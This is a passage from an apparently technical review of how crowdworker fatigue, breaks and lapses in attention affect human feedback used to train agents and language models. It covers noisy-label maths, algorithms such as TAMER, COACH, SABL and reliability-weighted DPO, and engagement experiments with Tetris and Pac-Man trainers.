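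For each task, thirty workers had no breaks, thirty sometimes had a break to read a comic, and thirty sometimes had a break to play a betting game. In the game, workers could bet part of their earnings at odds that gave them no average gain or loss. The researchers adjusted pay so that breaks did not change total compensation, and measured engagement by how much work people did before leaving.

The researchers published regression coefficients. If the regression counted completed items on the usual logarithmic scale, a coefficient b multiplies the expected number of items by e^b. This gives the following ratios:

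| Task | Betting game, compared with no break | Comic, compared with no break |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 3.0 times as many items | 4.6 times as many |
| Merging database entries | 1.3 times (could be chance) | 2.8 times as many |
| Identifying images | 0.5 times as many | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

Rzeszotarski and colleagues suspect that the game helped less with merging because it was too different from the task, so workers had to spend effort switching back. They also describe breaks as pushing people away from the image task, but only the game clearly did so, and that result was only just significant (p = 0.042). The large ratios also call for caution, because a few very persistent people can dominate the average in a group of thirty.

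Workers who had breaks may have kept going because they wanted to see the next comic or hoped to win a bet, so staying longer doesn't show that they were paying more attention. Accuracy and speed improved slightly with breaks, but neither change was significant. This is still mildly encouraging, because workers with breaks often did more items, and their accuracy might otherwise have dropped as they went on.

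The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. If workers' individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two groups of thirty would have an 80 percent chance of revealing a difference only if it was at least

2.8 × 10 × √(2/30) ≈ 7 points.

A break that raised accuracy from 85 to 89 percent would probably have gone undetected.

Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) tested what they called micro-diversions in *And Now for Something Completely Different*. A reader's notes on the paper, *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, describe a dice game and a story told in instalments. These appeared about every ten minutes, and workers could skip them. Both increased retention by about 20 percent in the Wikipedia task, but only the story helped with merging. In the image task, diversions reduced retention at first but increased it later. The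 diversions did not affect accuracy.

The tasks match those of the 2013 experiment and the results are similar, so the later paper may build on the same data. Counting the two as independent confirmation would therefore be unwise. Neither experiment involved training an agent, although rating an article is fairly similar to rating a chatbot's answer.

Offering optional breaks may not get people to rest. In the bachelor's thesis *Conversation Workflows with Micro-breaks in Conversational Crowdsourcing*, van der Veeken (2021) offered breaks to workers who did their tasks in a chat window. Workers took fewer breaks than they wanted, and nobody took the ones offered. Engagement and quality still rose slightly, so rest cannot explain the improvement.

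### Scheduled breaks and daily caps

*BanglaMemeX* (Sakib, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) made breaks compulsory. Over three months, three linguistics students in Bangladesh labelled 3,000 internet memes and explained the memes' metaphors in writing. They worked six to seven hours a day in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, separated by breaks of 10 to 15 minutes. A timer reminded them to stop, and they were not allowed to work on the memes during breaks. After a lot of hateful content, they got an extra 20 to 30 minutes of rest. The researchers also set a flexible cap of 40 to 50 memes per person per day.

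There was no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the labels would have been worse without the schedule, though it sounds sensible. The published agreement scores cover the whole project, so they don't show whether agreement fell during the day.

The evidence for the cap is weaker still. Sakib and colleagues chose it because the students reported becoming less attentive beyond 40 to 50 memes during a practice phase. The practice set contained only 50 memes, so it provided little evidence about attention beyond that range. The cap may rarely have applied anyway. A day of six to seven hours, minus the breaks, leaves about four and a half to six hours of labelling, enough for 27 to 35 memes at the reported average of ten minutes each.

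The students earned 5 taka per meme, or about 30 taka an hour at the average labelling pace, and nothing during breaks. They had to rest, but they could still earn more by hurrying through each block. A fairer test of the schedule would pay students by the hour, including breaks, and randomly choose which days each student works with scheduled breaks and which without. Students would need to label for the same total time on both kinds of day, because otherwise they would also do less work on days with breaks.

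Daily caps on open platforms, such as Suhr and Artzi's limit on playing time, also cannot stop people from working elsewhere afterwards. Fuentes works for five platforms and Fowler worked for four. A worker who reaches one requester's cap may move to another and start the first item there after a full day of similar work. Caps reduce income too, which gives workers a reason to open second accounts or take on more jobs at once.

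Dividing tasks that last hours into smaller parts would give workers places to stop. *Break It Down* (2015) compared large arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks with the same work split into small steps. The split tasks took longer overall, but the results were better and interruptions seemed to do less harm. If a company still paid the same amount for the whole task, though, the extra time would lower workers' hourly pay.

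Alternating between tasks, such as comparing answers and writing critiques, might reduce trainers' boredom without reducing their hours. According to the reader's notes, Dai and colleagues considered using different tasks as diversions but chose games and stories. Their participants could leave for another job on Mechanical Turk at any time, while a contractor on a single long project may have no other work to switch to.

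A paid ten-minute break in each hour raises the cost of each judgement by 20 percent if the working pace stays the same. This may not be worth the money in a short session. The paid workers who drew boxes around corn tassels lost very little accuracy over about forty minutes, so a break could not have restored much. Paid breaks are easier to justify for the long, irregular hours that Dzieza describes. One worker recalled a team spending 16 hours a day for several days producing the files of an imaginary company. The sessions in the break experiments were all far shorter.

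## What tired feedback teaches the agent, and how algorithms allow for it

A tired worker who clicks without reading makes good answers look worse and bad answers look better. When a tired trainer stops pressing keys, the algorithm has to infer what the missing feedback means. If strain or tiredness pushes many workers towards the same kind of answer, the agent learns to produce that kind of answer. More labels can make up for random clicks, but they can't correct a wrong inference about missing feedback or a bias that most workers share.

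### Random clicks make rewards look smaller

Suppose a worker clicks at random on a share λ of the pairs and judges the rest with care. Random clicks favour each answer half the time, so the worker chooses answer A with probability

P(observed) = (1 − λ)σ(Δr) + λ/2,

where Δr is the true reward gap between A and B, and σ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry model. If attentive workers prefer A 90 percent of the time and λ is 0.2, the data will show A winning 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 82 percent of the time. A reward model that makes no allowance for lapses then infers a gap of ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52, although the true gap is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20.

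The same shrinkage affects direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. *ROPO* (2024) proves that if a share η of the labels is flipped at random, the learned preference moves from P to P + (1 − 2P)η. A random click is wrong half the time, so if a share λ of clicks is random, η = λ/2. When λ is 20 percent, this formula also lowers a 90 percent preference to 82 percent.

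The table shows the effect of random clicks on a fifth of the pairs.

| True reward gap | Better answer wins, attentive workers | Better answer wins, with random clicks | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 3.00 | 95% | 86% | 1.83 |
| 5.00 | 99% | 89% | 2.14 |

Large gaps shrink the most. Even a very bad answer wins the 10 percent of comparisons in which a worker clicks on it by accident, so the inferred gap can never exceed 2.20. An answer 5 points worse than a good one therefore looks only slightly worse than an answer 3 points worse. But the order of the answers stays the same, so an agent trained on enough of these labels would still learn which answer people prefer.

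This holds only if lapses produce random choices, and real lapses may not. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected two of their students of labelling tweets on autopilot, and someone who compares answers that way might click "left" every time. Showing the two answers in random order makes the effect of this habit random, but it doesn't correct for a worker who picks the longer answer to avoid reading. If workers do that on a fifth of the pairs, the longer of two equally good answers wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60 percent of the time. The reward model then scores it ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher only because it is longer.

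### What lapses cost in labels

To see how many extra labels lapses require, count each correct label as +1 and each wrong one as −1. If workers are right with probability q, the average label is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Random variation in the average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of labels needed grows roughly as

n ∝ 1 / (2q − 1)².

When accuracy q falls from 80 to 70 percent, 2q − 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the requester needs (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as many labels. The exact factor depends on the goal. For example, a majority vote that is right about 95 percent of the time takes seven labels per pair at 80 percent accuracy and fifteen at 70 percent.

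Lapses multiply 2q − 1 by 1 − λ, so the requester needs 1/(1 − λ)² times as many labels. A worker who is 80 percent accurate when attentive but clicks at random on a third of the items is 70 percent accurate overall, so the requester again needs 2.25 times as many labels. If the worker had left those items blank, the requester would have needed only 1.5 times as many items to get the same information, because blanks don't dilute the careful answers as unmarked guesses do.

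Algorithms can correct for lapses by building the error rate into the model. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes one known flip rate for all labels. In practice, the researchers choose it by cross-validation, trying several rates and keeping the one that works best on data set aside for testing. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a flip probability for each item. A label with a flip probability of one half has no influence on training, and one with a higher probability can count as a vote for the other answer.

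A correct flip rate restores the size of the reward gaps but not the lost information, so the extra labels are still necessary. The rate is hard to estimate from the choices alone. If A wins 82 percent of the time, the true reward gap could be 1.52 with no lapses or 2.20 with random clicks on a fifth of the pairs. Very easy gold questions can distinguish these cases, because attentive workers almost never get them wrong.

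### What algorithms infer from silence

TAMER ignores silence, and so does COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduced it for trainers who judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour. Its update rule is

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a).

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is the step size, and f is the trainer's feedback. The gradient ∇π(s,a) shows how to change θ to make action a more likely in state s. Dividing by π(s,a) stops common actions from gaining an advantage only because they receive feedback more often.

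Suppose an agent has two actions and picks the good one with probability π = σ(θ). At θ = 0, it picks the good action half the time, and ∇π/π = 1 − π = 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, feedback of f = +1 for that action raises θ by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability rises to 56 percent. Feedback of +4 would raise it to 73 percent. If the trainer gives no feedback, f is zero and the policy doesn't change.

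Neither algorithm treats missing feedback as approval, but they respond differently to weaker praise. The researchers used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay put when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as evidence that staying was worth less than estimated, and the predicted score for staying fell below the score for driving. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The difference matters because tired trainers may give one reward where they used to give five.

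COACH also handles a trainer who praises everything without looking fairly well. In the two-action example, praise for the good action raises θ by 0.25 and praise for the bad one lowers it by 0.25. The agent tries each action equally often at this stage, so the changes cancel on average, although a run of bad actions could still shift the policy toward the bad action.

### Treating silence as evidence

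Silence can be informative. If a trainer punishes nearly every mistake and rarely praises anything, an action that draws no response was probably right. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, developed Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) to use such evidence. It describes a trainer with three numbers: the probability ε of misjudging an action, the probability μ⁺ of staying silent after an action that seems right, and the probability μ⁻ of staying silent after one that seems wrong. Then

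P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

A trainer who mostly punishes might have μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. This trainer is silent after 86 percent of right actions and 14 percent of wrong ones, so each silence multiplies the odds that the action was right by about 6. For a trainer who mostly praises, the two percentages are reversed, and silence is evidence that the action was wrong. If a trainer is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions, silence doesn't change these odds.

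If the punishing trainer gets tired and responds to only a fifth of the mistakes they notice, μ⁻ rises to 0.8. Silence now follows about 90 percent of right actions and 81 percent of wrong ones, so it should multiply the odds by only 1.1. If the agent then makes the same mistake five times and the trainer punishes it once, an algorithm that still uses the old numbers divides the odds by 19 for the punishment but multiplies them by about 1,400 for the four silences. It ends up assigning a probability of about 99 percent that the mistake is what the trainer wants.

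Loftin and colleagues tested SABL on people they recruited through email, online forums and social networks, including university students and amateur dog trainers. Participants taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points, and the dog had to run towards it. The researchers classified 227 cases by training strategy. Only 169 people took part, so some were probably counted more than once. The trainer mostly praised in 125 cases, responded to both right and wrong actions in 93, mostly punished in six, and rarely responded to anything in three.

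In the first study, the dog learned the whole task in 53 percent of sessions with SABL, 17 percent with a TAMER-like algorithm that ignored silence, and 19 percent with a Cobot-like one that counted silence as a reward of zero. Counting silence as zero gradually erases what the agent has learned, because its estimate for an action the trainer once praised drifts back towards zero as the trainer gives less feedback.

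Because trainers don't state their strategy, Loftin and colleagues also built I-SABL, which infers it. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in one situation, the algorithm can check how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions there, and use this to interpret silence in other situations. In a second study, whose participants were all dog trainers, the dog learned the whole task in 50 percent of sessions with I-SABL and 23 percent with SABL.

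A simulation tested the effect of an algorithm misinterpreting a trainer's silence. A program trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding certain obstacles, and the agent had to identify which of 192 possible behaviours the program was teaching. The table shows the average number of steps the agent needed.

| Simulated trainer | Algorithm infers the strategy | Assumes praise and punishment | Assumes mostly praise | Assumes mostly punishment |
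|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and punishes | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly praises | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

When the trainer mostly praised but the algorithm assumed mostly punishment, the algorithm treated silence after each mistake as approval, and in most runs the agent never learned the task. I-SABL avoided this, but its simulated trainers kept the same strategy throughout. A trainer who starts by responding to everything and ends by responding to almost nothing has no single strategy for I-SABL to infer. In the grid simulation, the strategies I-SABL could infer did not include rarely responding, because few participants had trained that way.

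### Is no news good news?

*Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* directly tested how an algorithm should interpret silence. Its 26 volunteers watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to respond, yet they were silent 30 percent of the time on average. At first the researchers did not tell them what silence would mean. Later they told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean he had made no mistake, and the other half that he would take it to mean he could have done better. Everyone then judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that they looked new.

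The researchers used each volunteer's feedback to guide an agent that was also learning from the game's points, and measured the agent's average score over 1,000 games.

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Volunteers with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Volunteers told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| Volunteers told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

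Telling people that silence meant approval made their feedback less useful. But when volunteers had been told nothing about what silence meant, the agent learned best if the algorithm counted silence as approval. Counting it as approval worked better even for volunteers who had been told that silence meant disapproval.

Counting silence as approval may have worked because most of the moves in the filmed games were reasonable, whatever the volunteers meant by their silence. The researchers had played those games themselves, and when they replaced the volunteers' feedback with "good" for every move, the agent did better than with "bad" for every move. It would therefore be risky to conclude that algorithms should treat a tired trainer's silence as approval.

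Treating silence as approval would harm a competent agent even though the assumption would usually be right. If the agent makes a mistake on one move in twenty and an exhausted trainer says nothing, the algorithm would reinforce the mistakes as strongly as the good moves, and the agent would learn to repeat its mistakes. Ignoring silence wastes some information when the trainer is alert, but it is safer when the trainer may have stopped watching.

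### When most workers lean the same way

Random clicks pull every comparison towards 50 percent. If working conditions instead push workers towards a particular kind of answer, that answer gains votes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe this by letting the reward depend on the worker's state s, such as their mood or attention:

P_s(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A|s) − r(B|s)).

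The reward model learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states in which people worked. If the states vary randomly around a stable preference, their effects fade as labels accumulate. A shift in one direction remains. Suppose attentive, unstrained workers choose A with probability p₀, and a share f of the judgements come from workers whose state raises this probability by δ. The average becomes

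p = p₀ + fδ.

Suppose answers A and B are equally good, but a fifth of the judgements come from tired workers, who choose A 65 percent of the time instead of 50. A then wins 50 + 0.2 × 15 = 53 percent of all comparisons. The reward model therefore scores A higher than B by ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12, when the two scores should be equal.

Majority voting makes this worse. A wins 53 percent of such pairs with one vote per pair, 54.5 percent with three independent votes, and about 97 percent with 1,001. Voting removes errors that differ from worker to worker and leaves whatever the workers have in common.

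Training can enlarge the effect. Language models are usually trained with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training reaches the ideal balance between reward and penalty, an undeserved lead of Δr multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(Δr/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A lead of 0.12 raises the odds by 13 percent if β is 1, but more than triples them if β is 0.1.

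Workers who share a manager, a schedule or a stream of upsetting material may also make correlated judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 workers in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their judgements carry about as much information as those of 48 independent workers. Correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but does not change it. Testing the reward model on held-out judgements would not reveal the shift either if the same workers made those judgements.

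All of these numbers are illustrations. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, but has no data that confirm it. The hypothesis is that workers who spend a long time with distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. This is an effect of strain more than ordinary tiredness. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who remove violent or abusive posts, and nobody has shown that people who compare chatbot answers are affected in the same way.

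The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of the same open model and measure the emotional style of the answers. It would show whether the measurements work, but not whether the workers' state caused any difference, because companies may also make chatbots warm on purpose. The most direct test needs records that only AI companies and their contractors have. If the hypothesis is right, workers' preference for unconditional support should grow with their exposure to distressing material, even after accounting for changes in topics and instructions. The same records could show whether workers choose longer or more confident answers as a shift goes on, which would be a more ordinary sign of fatigue.

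### Learning which trainers to trust

When several trainers judge the same agent, an algorithm can estimate how accurate each one is and give the better ones more weight. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, do this while the agent is still learning:

1. For each trainer, the algorithm counts how often they called a given move right (h⁺) or wrong (h⁻).
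2. It estimates the probability P that the move really is the best one. The estimate combines the points the agent has earned in the game with the trainer's feedback, and starts from the assumption that the trainer is right half the time.
3. It updates the trainer's accuracy to C = [P × h⁺ + (1 − P) × h⁻] / (h⁺ + h⁻). If a trainer called the move right eight times and wrong twice, and P is 0.9, then C = (7.2 + 0.2)/10 = 0.74. The new C changes P, so the algorithm repeats these two calculations several times.
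4. It averages C over the situations the agent meets and uses the result to weight everything the trainer says.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this on a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracy ranged from 20 to 90 percent. Each gave feedback on about a fifth of the moves. The estimates of their accuracy settled close to the true values, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed every trainer was 80 percent accurate. It even learned from the worst trainers, because once the algorithm knows that someone is wrong 80 percent of the time, it can reverse their answers and treat them as 80 percent accurate. If fatigue makes a worker click at random, however, their accuracy drifts towards 50 percent, and reversing their answers doesn't help.

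Many tasks have no game score to check trainers against, so *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) checks them against one another. Suppose a trainer with a trust score of 0.9 calls a move good and two trainers with scores of 0.6 call it bad. If the move is good, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is bad, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the move is good is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80 percent, although it would be judged bad by majority vote.

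The algorithm then raises the trust score of every trainer who agreed with the verdict and lowers the score of every trainer who didn't, with larger changes when the verdict is more certain. Early scores are unreliable, so the algorithm relies mainly on a weighted vote at first and gradually shifts to the calculation above. In tests with 50 simulated trainers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions, this combination was usually more accurate than majority voting. Majority voting did slightly better when all the trainers were equally reliable and less than 75 percent accurate, because there were no better trainers to find. In a separate navigation task with five simulated trainers who were right 70 percent of the time on average, the agent came about 90 percent of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70 percent for an agent with a single trainer.

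*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to real judgements of chatbot answers. One of its datasets, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. The algorithm estimates the best label for each pair, scores each person by how well their choices match those labels, and uses the scores to improve the estimates. It then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable people agree. Average reliability was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. A few people scored below 0.4, mostly because they had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so a low score did not necessarily mean careless work.

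When Huang and colleagues added this method to DPO, a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. A Qwen model's win rate fell slightly, from 78.2 to 77.1 percent, although the model improved on the other benchmark. Part of the benefit may come from dropping doubtful pairs, since the algorithm classed 29 percent of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12 percent under simple averaging. *RE-PO* (2025) also found a group of people with low reliability in MultiPref and gave them less weight.

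These methods score people as unreliable when they disagree with the consensus, so they can't detect a bias that most people share. If most workers are tired and favour longer answers, the few who still read carefully will get the lowest scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting people by how consistently they answer when a question returns later, in different words or in a different order. This would protect careful workers with unusual opinions, but it would also reward someone who consistently picks the longer answer.

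### Can one number follow a worker who tires?

Most of these algorithms give each person a single score for all their work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common approach that also uses one score per person and keeps it the same in every context. Such a score can identify a careless worker, but it can't identify an hour in which a usually careful worker does poorly.

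Scores that update during the work may still change too slowly. Suppose a trainer in Guo and colleagues' system has been right in 90 of 100 judgements, each of which counted fully towards their trust score, giving a score of (90 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 0.89. If they then tire and get only 10 of the next 20 right, the score falls to 101/122 = 0.83, although their current accuracy is 50 percent. Yamagata and colleagues' algorithm multiplies the weight of old estimates by 0.98 at each update, which limits its memory to roughly the last 50 updates if new evidence is equally precise each time. But it calculates the new estimates from each trainer's full record in a given situation, so old, careful answers still count. The simulated trainers in the experiments never changed, so the experiments did not test whether the algorithm could track someone who tires.

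In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for such changes in 2,571 real crowdworkers, who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Average accuracy was 94.9 percent. Only 18 people, or 0.7 percent, were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half than in the first, and nine of them had passed the attention checks. Other workers did well on the same photographs, so harder images don't explain the drops. Chance may explain a few, since a worker with a steady accuracy of 85 percent would show a drop this large in about one session in fifty, though at 95 percent it would happen less than once in a thousand.

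The changes in individual workers' accuracy don't all look like gradual fatigue. Worker 454 was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then got much worse. Worker 1004 fell to about 15 percent accuracy around photographs 100 to 120 and then recovered completely. Worker 54 improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. Giving each worker a single score for the whole session would therefore be inaccurate for part of it.

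Mou and colleagues used these three records to test a system that either classifies a photograph itself or passes it to a person. This task differs from training an agent, but it also requires estimating how far to trust someone at a given moment. One version of the system treated the person's accuracy as fixed, another learned a separate rule for each point in the session, and a third used a neural network that also received the person's recent results.

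| Simulated worker, based on | Fixed accuracy | Separate rule for each point | Network with recent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Worker 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Worker 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

The network also did 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points better when the researchers replayed the workers' real answers, although the last gain could be due to chance.

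These gains do not show that the system can detect fatigue in a worker it has not trained on. It had trained on simulated sessions that followed the same worker's changes in performance, so it had already learned when that worker would decline. Withholding the recent results lowered its performance by at most 0.36 points. Those results helped more when the simulated worker departed from the familiar pattern. The researchers also chose three people with unusually large changes, and the potential gains would be far smaller for most of the 2,571.

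In other tests, researchers assume how fatigue develops. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that uses people's mood and fatigue to help choose who should label an item. The researchers tested it on simulated people whose fatigue rose whenever they passed a set number of labels.

An algorithm that gives each worker a fixed score needs more extra labels the more sharply the worker's attention falls. Suppose a worker never lapses in the first half of a session and clicks at random on 40 percent of pairs in the second half. If individual labels are fairly noisy, an algorithm that weights both halves equally needs only about 6 percent more labels than one that weights each half correctly. If the worker clicks at random throughout the second half, equal weighting needs twice as many labels as correct weighting. Tracking each worker over time is therefore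 useful mainly for catching collapses in attention, and much less useful for gentle declines.

Tracking one worker's accuracy also takes a lot of checking. A score based on the last 30 gold questions, like the one Hata and colleagues used, covers about 40 minutes of work, but its standard error is still about 7 percentage points for a worker who is 80 percent accurate. A requester with thousands of workers could instead estimate how accuracy usually changes with time on task, and give everyone's later labels slightly less weight if it falls. That average would still miss the lapse of worker 1004, who lost track for about twenty photographs and then got them right again.

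## Agents that show their progress or react when feedback drops

An algorithm that gives less weight to a tired trainer's answers still cannot recover judgements the trainer never made. Some researchers have instead tried to keep trainers involved by changing what they see while they work. The screen may show how well the agent is playing, how uncertain it is, or how it ranks against agents that other people are training. The agent may also be programmed to play badly when its trainer stops giving feedback.

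Several of these methods made people train for longer or press keys more often, but the agents did not always learn more. Earlier researchers also disagreed about how much feedback an agent needs. According to *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some recommended as much as possible, some thought the gains didn't justify the extra feedback, and others found that frequent feedback can do harm.

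### Two bar charts above a Tetris board

In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), Li, Whiteson and colleagues tested two displays on people who trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris. They recruited 70 people aged 19 to 63 through email, Facebook, flyers and posters. Participants trained their agents online, as often as they liked, for seven days. The researchers excluded 19 people who never started or who came back under the wrong ID and so trained more than one agent, which left 51.

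Everyone pressed one key for a good placement and another for a bad one, and could press repeatedly for a stronger rating. Sixteen people saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a progress chart, with a bar for each game showing how many lines the agent had cleared. The other 19 saw an uncertainty chart, with a bar for each piece showing how unsure the agent was about its placement.

The researchers calculated uncertainty from how much the current board differed from boards on which the trainer had already given feedback:

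U(s) = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃.

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current board s to the three most similar boards with feedback. Each board is a list of 46 numbers, such as the column heights and the number of holes. The distance between two boards is the square root of the summed squared differences between their lists.

Suppose the three distances are 100, 200 and 300. The uncertainty is 55 + 60 + 45 = 160. If the trainer presses a key, the current board becomes one of the boards with feedback, so the three distances become 0, 100 and 200, and the bar drops to 0 + 30 + 30 = 60. The drop is the same whether the key is right, wrong or random.

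The learning algorithm did not use either chart, so any effect on the agents had to come through the trainers. The table gives averages, and the first four measures are relative to the group without a chart. Presses per piece are calculated from the other figures.

| Measure | No chart | Progress chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Pieces placed during training | 1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
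| Key presses | 1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Key presses per piece | 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Lines cleared per game by the final agent | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both charts kept people training for longer. The number of pieces increased more than the time did because trainers could choose how fast the pieces fell. People with the progress chart pressed more keys in total but less than a third as many per piece. They may have kept watching long after the agent had become competent, when trainers usually give less feedback. People with the uncertainty chart pressed keys far more often, and their feedback declined much more slowly during training.

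The evidence about the agents' skill is much weaker. The researchers report p = 0.27 for the higher score with the progress chart and p = 0.24 for the lower score with the uncertainty chart, using one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would double both values, so chance alone would produce differences this large in about half of such experiments. Li and colleagues still conclude that the progress chart improved the agents and the uncertainty chart made them worse. They point out that the three groups kept the same order throughout most of training, but this adds little evidence because the successive measurements come from the same few agents.

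### People improve the number they are shown

Li and colleagues explain the results with the management saying "you get what you measure". People who see a number try to improve it and pay less attention to everything else. The researchers wanted to raise the number of cleared lines, so trainers who tried to improve it were working towards the right goal. Trainers who tried to lower the uncertainty bar could do so by pressing any key.

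The researchers found some support for this in the boards on which people gave feedback. They reduced the 46 numbers to two main dimensions, roughly the height of the stack and whether it was higher in the middle or at the sides. Trainers with the progress chart kept mostly to boards between these two shapes, while trainers with the uncertainty chart gave feedback on a much wider range. The difference appeared after about 300 pieces, when the agents were still improving. Some people with the uncertainty chart kept to a narrower range of boards, and their agents did better.

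The researchers then ran a simulation to test whether random key presses could explain the lower scores. They took the records of the 16 trainers who had no chart and assumed that silence meant a neutral opinion. Wherever a trainer had been silent, they added a random "good" or "bad" with probability ε, then trained a new agent on the altered record. At ε = 0.25, the agents' final scores and average uncertainty came close to those in the uncertainty group. After the first 400 pieces, ε = 0.5 matched that group's uncertainty better, which suggests that trainers pressed more carelessly once the agent had stopped improving.

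The simulation shows that random pressing could explain the scores, but other habits might produce similar ones. For instance, trainers might have praised every doubtful placement. Either habit would do more damage than giving no feedback, because TAMER ignores silence.

Li and colleagues conclude that encouraging more feedback helps only if trainers don't feel forced to judge moves they have no strong opinion about. The same concern applies to payment rules such as CerealBar's bonus for frequent feedback, which gave workers a reason to respond even when they were unsure.

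Personality may affect how people respond to the charts. Among trainers with the uncertainty chart, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). They may have wanted to relieve an agent that seemed unsure. But only 38 people completed the questionnaire, and the researchers calculated 24 correlations. Even if no real relationships existed, 24 independent tests would have about a 9 percent chance of producing at least one result this strong.

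An agent can also show uncertainty through its gaze. Li and colleagues cite work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which an agent's gaze revealed what it was unsure about and what it might do next. People then gave redundant guidance less often, but the agent did not learn any better. This could still help a tired trainer reach the same result with less work.

### An agent that plays badly when ignored

In their feedback-frequency experiment, Knox and colleagues tried to regain trainers' attention by changing how the agent played. They expected an agent that "misbehaved" whenever feedback dropped would receive more feedback and therefore learn better.

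After each Tetris piece, the program updated two numbers:

a ← 0.2a + x and b ← 0.2b + 1,

where x is 1 if the trainer gave feedback on that piece and 0 otherwise. Both numbers start at zero, and the feedback frequency is a/b. The factor of 0.2 makes the program forget quickly. After a long run of steady feedback, a and b are both about 1.25, so the frequency is 1. If the trainer is silent once, a falls to 0.25 and the frequency to 0.2. A second silence lowers it to 0.04, and a single key press then raises it to about 0.81.

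The agent ranked all possible placements by the feedback it expected for each. It then chose one of five at random: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down the list, the middle one or the worst. The less frequent the feedback, the more likely the agent was to choose a poor placement.

The researchers randomly assigned undergraduates to three groups:

- For 19 students, the agent always chose the placement it thought best.
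- For 30 students, the agent misbehaved when the student's own feedback dropped.
- For another 30 students, the agent misbehaved when the feedback of a matched student in the second group had dropped.

Comparison with the matched group separated the effect of bad play in general from that of bad play that responds to the trainer. If only the timing mattered, students would have given more feedback when the agent was reacting to them.

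The method did not work as planned. Agents in both misbehaving groups learned less than agents that always tried their best (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024). The deliberate mistakes these agents made during training did not directly lower their test scores, because the researchers tested every agent in separate games where it always chose its preferred placement. In the full sample, the groups did not differ significantly in how often students gave feedback.

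Knox and colleagues then looked only at students whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines per game, since deliberate mistakes are hard to notice in an agent that already plays badly. This left 16 students with ordinary agents and 10 in each of the other groups. Among these students, those whose agents reacted to them gave feedback most often, but the difference from the ordinary group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

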